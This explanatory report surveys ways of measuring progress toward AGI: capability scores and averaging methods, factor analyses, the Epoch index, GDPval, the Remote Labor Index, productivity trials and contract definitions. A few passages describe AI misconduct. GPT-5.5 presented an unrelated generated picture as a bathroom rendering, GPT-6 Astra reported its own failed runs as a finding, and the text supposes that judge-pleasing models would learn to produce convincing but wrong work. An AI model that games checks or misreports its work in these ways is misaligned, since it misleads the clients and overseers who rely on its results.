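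Equal weights have odd effects, even though they look neutral. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts for 1% of the score, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the breakdown gives little reason to project that rise forward in a straight line, which would reach 100% in early 2029. Ten of the 30 points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in this assessment. Speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not improve, and they account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their project page in August 2026, so there is no later score to check the projection against.

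The zero for memory storage is the most informative score in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model must relearn the context in every new interaction. Developers compensate with search tools and very long inputs that let a model reread everything relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because rereading takes too much computation once a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

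GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with a workaround of this kind, but those games take minutes rather than weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that a new benchmark based on a complex board game suggests AI struggles to learn from experience. This benchmark is closer to what the storage tests are meant to measure, but the result predates Astra.

### The problem with averages

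Suppose a system scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in memory storage. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90, which makes the system look close to AGI even though it could never learn a new colleague's name. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0.

Choosing between these means implies a view of how abilities work together. Strengths can make up for weaknesses in the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean treats every ability as indispensable, as the model of OpenCog's argument does by multiplying its ten components. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

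Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines a whole family of means instead of choosing one:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate. The coherence measure is the average over this range:

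$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

A single zero would reduce every mean with $p$ at or below 0 to nothing, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of about one millionth of full marks. The table applies the method to the imaginary system above and gives Fourati's results for the two real ones. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

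| Measure | Nine scores of 100 and one of 0 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 90 | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 81 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 25 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | 38 | 7 | 24 |

The floor affects the geometric mean far too much. It raises the imaginary system's geometric mean from 0 to 25. A floor of one thousandth of full marks would raise GPT-5's from 16 to about 31, and a floor of one hundredth would raise it to about 39. Nobody has measured memory storage finely enough to choose between these floors.

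The same arithmetic makes the measure easy to game. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while everything else stays the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, and its geometric mean from 16 to about 55. More than half of the increase in the geometric mean would come from the first percentage point of memory. A developer could therefore raise the score a lot by giving a model minimal ability in each area where it has none.

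Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because designers can raise or lower a benchmark's scores by choosing easier or harder questions. Within about a year, the best ARC-AGI-2 scores had passed 90%.

Averages also hide weaknesses within each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes full marks for deduction and planning and zero for card sorting. Fourati calculates that this score falls to 19% with a geometric mean that keeps Hendrycks and colleagues' weights.

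### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 avoids the problem by not having a total. It lists eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distraction

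Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to report it separately.

Evaluators would test each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, and an independent organisation would audit the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults would do the same tasks. For each faculty, the system would get a percentile, meaning the share of those adults it outperforms. A system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one that scored below it on any faculty would probably struggle in some.

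Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would. A typical adult is below the median on at least one faculty, so an AI system could be as capable as a typical adult and still fall short of this standard.

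Burnell and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge its limits. AI systems may have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance directly with lasers, and some human abilities may not matter for machines. Tools complicate testing because, if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for history only measures how well it searches. The framework's predictive validity is also unknown, since researchers have not yet established whether a weakness in one faculty predicts failures in real work. Companies would still need to test a system on the particular job they want it to do.

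The framework has not yet produced a measurement of progress. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. To help fill the gaps, DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Burnell and colleagues opened the contest on 17 March 2026, gave entrants a month, and promised results on 1 June.

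Little public evidence shows what the contest produced. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how one entrant built the Optimizer Benchmark, a test of executive functions. The contest does not appear to have produced a profile of a real model so far. Even excellent entries would provide only the tests, and DeepMind would still need to give them to a large, representative group of people.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

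Human intelligence tests work partly because abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. A single statistical factor, which he called g, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. A psychologist can therefore use an hour of puzzles to learn something about abilities the puzzles did not cover. If the abilities of AI systems are not correlated in this way, good scores on tests of some abilities are little evidence about others.

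Several researchers have looked for a common factor in benchmark scores, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. An early study of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The factors were correlated, but the largest explained only 33% of the shared variation. Later studies found one dominant factor. It explained 66% of the variation among 591 models in work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 75% among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% among 19 models in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The figure was almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although two smaller factors were also stronger than chance would produce.

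That 90% is not directly comparable with the human figures because Krakauer used only five benchmarks. With so few, one factor has to explain at least 20% even if the benchmarks are unrelated.

A bigger problem is that the models differ in age. If children between five and fifteen took tests of spelling, arithmetic and long jump, their scores would be strongly correlated because older children are better at all three. That would not mean that spelling and jumping draw on the same ability. Krakauer points out that early language models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and try to improve on the same benchmarks.

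Comparing models of similar age reduces this effect. Using four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released in the year to March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The decline may mean models are becoming more specialised, but as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few to confirm it.

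Finding a strong factor also does not show what causes it. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call the factor they found "achievement" because it resembles the knowledge people accumulate more than the ability to solve new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, which alone would produce a strong factor.

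The abilities missing from these benchmarks matter most for AGI. Krakauer's main set covers general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, but not hearing or remembering previous conversations. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person. The correlations justify using a few text benchmarks to predict scores on similar ones, but they give little reason to expect that a model with high scores can also learn on the job.

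Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators don't need to assume any hidden intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn at random from the ones it might face. They also propose measuring how its success changes as tasks get harder. This definition avoids the question of whether a common factor exists, but someone still has to decide how often each kind of task should come up. Goertzel raised the same problem with the weights in universal intelligence.

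### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the common factor to practical use. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks with a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores.

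This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 30% on an old benchmark, model B scores 90% on it and 20% on a new one, and model C scores 80% on the new one. If $a_b$ is 1 for both benchmarks, B is 3.0 units above A and C is 2.8 units above B, so C is 5.8 units above A. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have been tested on both old and new ones.

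Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of the readings from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
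| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Fable 5 scored highest, but its interval overlaps those of several rivals. The data do not include the models released that autumn. Epoch AI found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. If the faster trend continued, a record-setting model in early December would score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

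The ECI agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, compared with METR's own November estimate of 3.6 months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that both measures accelerated in 2024, the ECI by 90% and the time horizon by 40%. This is some evidence of convergent validity, but it is weaker than it looks because both measures rely heavily on programming.

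The ECI inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on those benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open models do so more aggressively. A model that is excellent in one field may get a low score, so Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Past scores can change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 in the earlier analysis to 153.1 in September. The scale also has no maximum and no mark for an average adult, so the ECI can show that progress has sped up but not how much remains before AGI.

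### Are people the right target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using people as the standard at all. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they don't notice the problems they can't solve. For example, many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with modern chess programs.

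Goldfeder and colleagues would aim instead for a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure how quickly it learns new tasks.

They also object to definitions that go beyond human abilities and require ability at everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is better than the rest when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every conceivable problem, but it is a much weaker objection to a system that is good at real-world problems, because those have patterns a learner can exploit.

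Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the objection confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, because a brain that could in principle learn anything computable might still be able to learn only a small part of it in a lifetime.

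Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human standard on the different grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then uses people as the example of it. That is a fair complaint about the word "general", but the human standard has a practical advantage for measurement, because testers can recruit a thousand adults and see how well they do. "Anything important" is much harder to turn into a test, since someone would have to decide which tasks are important.

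The objection does reveal a weakness in human-based scores. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2025, so a system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would gain no points for it. They accept this because they set out to measure human-level AI. They list other kinds of AI separately and note that some could arrive before AGI, including a system that can do all of AI research by itself. A model could do that and still have an AGI score of only 90% because it could not remember conversations from the day before.

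## Paid work and profit as tests of AGI

A company that wants an AI system to keep its accounts needs to know whether the accounts will be right, not how well the system remembers conversations or folds imaginary cubes. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in similarly practical terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer principles from the company that put less emphasis on AGI.

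Measuring this requires deciding what the words mean. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations. Suppose that AI outperforms people at all computer work but no physical work, and that computer work makes up 45% of working hours and 60% of wages. The system then meets the definition by wages but not by hours. "Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing equally good work for less money. "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does excellent work only under supervision.

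The work that people are paid for, including jobs on a freelance website, also changes as machines take it over. Companies once employed many people to do arithmetic, but people no longer count arithmetic as economically valuable work. A fixed list of today's work avoids this problem, and the two best-known attempts to measure economic ability both use such a list.

### GDPval

OpenAI built its own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. The researchers favoured occupations done mostly on computers, such as accounting, law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. For example, a lawyer might ask for a legal memo and attach the documents needed to write it. The full set has 1,320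 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

Another professional does each task as well. An expert in the same field then compares the two answers without knowing which came from the AI. Each comparison takes about an hour, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. A model's score is the share of tasks on which the expert judges its answer at least as good as the professional's. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

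When GDPval came out in the autumn of 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, narrowly losing to the human experts. One Useful Thing predicted that the next generation of models would beat the experts if the trend continued. The trend did continue, with OpenAI reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The early models had lost mainly because they formatted their answers badly or did not follow the instructions exactly, and less often because they invented facts. Developers can train away formatting and instruction-following faults quite quickly.

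OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it released GPT-6 Astra, so its published results did not show whether Astra met the company's own definition of AGI. OpenAI's president was speaking of an "AGI era" at the time (EconoTimes, 2026).

A high GDPval score would not have settled the question either, because a job is more than a set of separate tasks. Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his job includes teaching, research, writing, annual reports and supporting students. An AI system could write better annual reports than Mollick does and still be unable to notice that a student is about to drop out. GDPval also gives the model complete instructions, while in many jobs much of the work is finding out what the client or manager wants.

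Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where the best models will matter first, but a worse way to test OpenAI's definition, which is about most work rather than the most profitable part of it.

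### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used whole projects that freelancers had already completed. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, which were worth about $144,000 in total. Half of the projects kept had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

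For each project, the AI system gets the client's brief and the input files. One project is a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree surgery company, made to fit a recorded voiceover. Another is a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Human evaluators compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

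In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that the work was not of professional quality in 45.6% of the failures and was incomplete or malformed in 35.7%, with videos cut short or folders left empty.

The rate has risen quickly since then:

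| Model | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise.

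Part of the increase in scores comes from a better harness. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until the work passed or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for every model except Fable 5, which had $150, not much less than the freelancers' median price. An employer could use the same setup, so the higher scores are a fair measure of what AI can now do, but they are less useful for judging how much the models themselves improved.

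The index also omits so much work that a system could score 100% and still be unable to do most of the world's paid work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the hidden parts of a website's software. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

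### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Although both tests use real professional work and human judges, anyone estimating one score from the other would have been far off.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One task from a job | A whole freelance project |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio, architecture and data |
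| Judge's question | Which of these two answers is better? | Would a client accept this as finished work? |
| Does the judge know which is the AI's? | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2's score | 70.9% | 2.5% |

The size of the unit may account for much of the gap. Suppose a project has ten parts and a client will reject it if any part is below standard. A model that does each part acceptably 69% of the time, with independent failures, would complete 2.4% of the projects. At 91.5% per part, it would complete 41%. A model could therefore go from the first Remote Labor Index score to the latest one while its success rate on separate tasks rose by a third.

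The kind of work matters too. Language models learn mainly from text, and GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document. To make an animation or a 3D model, an agent has to operate unfamiliar programs and look carefully at the result. Judges on the Remote Labor Index also know which work came from a professional, which could make them stricter with the AI's work. The effect is unlikely to be large, since many of the early failures involved problems such as missing files.

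GDPval is more informative for an accountant who wants a first draft to check, while the Remote Labor Index is more informative for a client who wants to hand over a project and get it back finished. The Remote Labor Index is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

METR's time horizon depends on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's graph therefore can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do freelance work in general.

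### Who can judge the work?

Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted this automatic judge until it agreed with people about the older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. It then used the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
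| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models correctly but greatly overrated the new ones. One project shows how this can happen. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive but unrelated picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer use AI agents are still worst at.

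This is a serious problem for tracking economic ability cheaply. An automatic judge that was accurate for last year's models can be wrong about this year's, because better models make mistakes that are harder to see. The problem could get worse if developers trained their models to satisfy the judge, since the models would learn to produce work that looks convincing even when it is wrong.

### Epoch AI's office tasks

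Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index, has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale that autumn, giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result on a list of requirements they would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models again for the November round. None met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which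 had the two highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result if a colleague had submitted it. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one task, Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The report may have been clear, well organised and correctly formatted, but its main conclusion was wrong.

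Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. Despite having many examples of Epoch AI's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple one.

An important weakness of the trial is that its scores can understate progress. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt and Epoch AI had begun to automate that step in its daily work. The scores therefore omit the clearest success of the exercise. If Epoch AI keeps removing every task that models master, models could end up doing half of the staff's routine work while the number of tasks they pass stays at zero. The ARC-AGI series has the same problem. Epoch AI could avoid it by reporting how many tasks it has retired, along with the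 scores on those that remain.

The tasks also come from one small research organisation, whose staff know a lot about AI and have high standards for charts, so the results may be quite different in, say, an insurance office. The method is still valuable because any employer can copy it, and AI's performance on an employer's own work is a better guide to what it can do there than a public benchmark.

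### Do the tools make people faster?

AI can be useful at work long before it can replace anyone. METR measured its usefulness to programmers in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Companies often base claims about productivity on impressions like these.

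METR started a larger trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI could have had no effect in either group.

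The true benefit was probably larger, because programmers' reluctance to work without AI biased the sample. Some refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back certain tasks, often the ones on which AI would have helped most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each. The real saving is 26%, but if the programmer keeps the last two out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

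METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to do the slow tasks. And it could no longer time the work accurately, because some participants worked on something else while an agent was running. It concluded that the new data were only very weak evidence of how much faster programmers had become.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, avoids most of these difficulties by letting everyone use AI. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same program, which gives an AI model extra training, run as fast as possible. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

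This is a much better design, but the pilot covers only one task. A stopwatch can measure the result, and AI has improved fastest at work that can be measured this way. The study also compares one model with another, so it does not show how either compares with using no AI. Its result cannot be multiplied by those of the earlier trials to get a total, because the people, tasks and definitions of success differed.

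METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, in which METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

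These studies measure what people and AI do together, which is different from what OpenAI's definition requires. Spreadsheets made accountants many times faster, but that was not a sign that spreadsheets were close to replacing them. A speed-up does not show how close the AI itself is to AGI, but it still matters for forecasting, because AI that makes its own developers faster could bring AGI sooner.

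### Checkable and open-ended work

In nearly all of these tests, models do best where success is easy to define. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing, and note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks. A plausible reason for the gap is that training by reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can check quickly, while it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR's results on tasks that need judgement also support the argument.

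The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI can improve at work that no computer program can reliably check. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, although the failure of the automatic judge shows that programs can't reliably tell whether a client would accept an advertisement or a ring design. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, had already treated the July results as a sign of rising automation, when the best score was about 16%. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 assignments that included starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mollick called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning superb at some things and poor at others.

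Whether the two kinds of work are diverging depends partly on how one measures the difference. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 45 to 55 percentage points, which could be taken as divergence. But the ratio of the two rates falls from 10 to about 2.4, which could be taken as a sign that open-ended work is catching up.

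The two sides also mean different things by work that is hard to check. A freelance brief states what the client wants, even if only a person can judge the result. In the research Kapoor and colleagues have in mind, the agent has to decide which question is worth asking. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote, but those agents were older than Fable 5.2, so the test would be worth repeating. The freelance results refute the idea that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answer. They do not show that AI can choose its own goals well, and Astra's misreading of its own failed experiment suggests that it still has trouble even evaluating its own work.

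Kapoor and colleagues also claim that human and organisational change sets the pace of AI's effects, which does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. They leave open whether delays such as long clinical trials can be shortened, and ask whether regulators could safely replace parts of a trial with computer simulations. If they are right about the pace, a system could meet OpenAI's definition in tests years before it had much effect on wages, employment or profits. Economic statistics would then be a slow way to detect AGI, and a steady economy would be poor evidence that it had not arrived.

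### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, whose board would decide when the company had built AGI. The board could have denied its largest investor access to a system by declaring it AGI, even though nobody knew how to test whether a system met the definition.

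In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet it once it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

Profit is attractive as a test because accountants measure it every year under rules that both sides accept. The threshold is clear, and a company cannot reach it by having its systems memorise benchmark answers. But the reported wording left room for dispute, because the systems only had to be capable of making the money. If they had earned $40 billion and sales were growing, someone would still have had to judge whether they could earn the rest.

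Profit is very weak evidence of generality. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and the oil company Saudi Aramco made slightly more. A narrow AI product could make as much if enough people paid for it. For example, a system that only designed new drugs might earn more than $100 billion without being able to write a letter.

The profit test can also miss an AGI that exists, because the company that built it might make little or no profit. If three companies each built an AGI in the same year, competition could push the price down to little more than the cost of running it, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. A company might also give its AGI away, or spend everything it earned on new data centres.

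The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. Under the new contract, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified a declaration of AGI.

An expert panel can consider generality directly, which a profit test can't. It could look at GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the results of trials like Epoch AI's, and ask what a system still fails to do. But it would need a definition, and the companies did not publish one. The experts would have faced the same choices about "most", "outperform" and "autonomous", this time with a large share of OpenAI's revenue depending on the answer, and OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft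 from a late one.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on the definition of AGI. They continue until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of how far OpenAI's technology has advanced.
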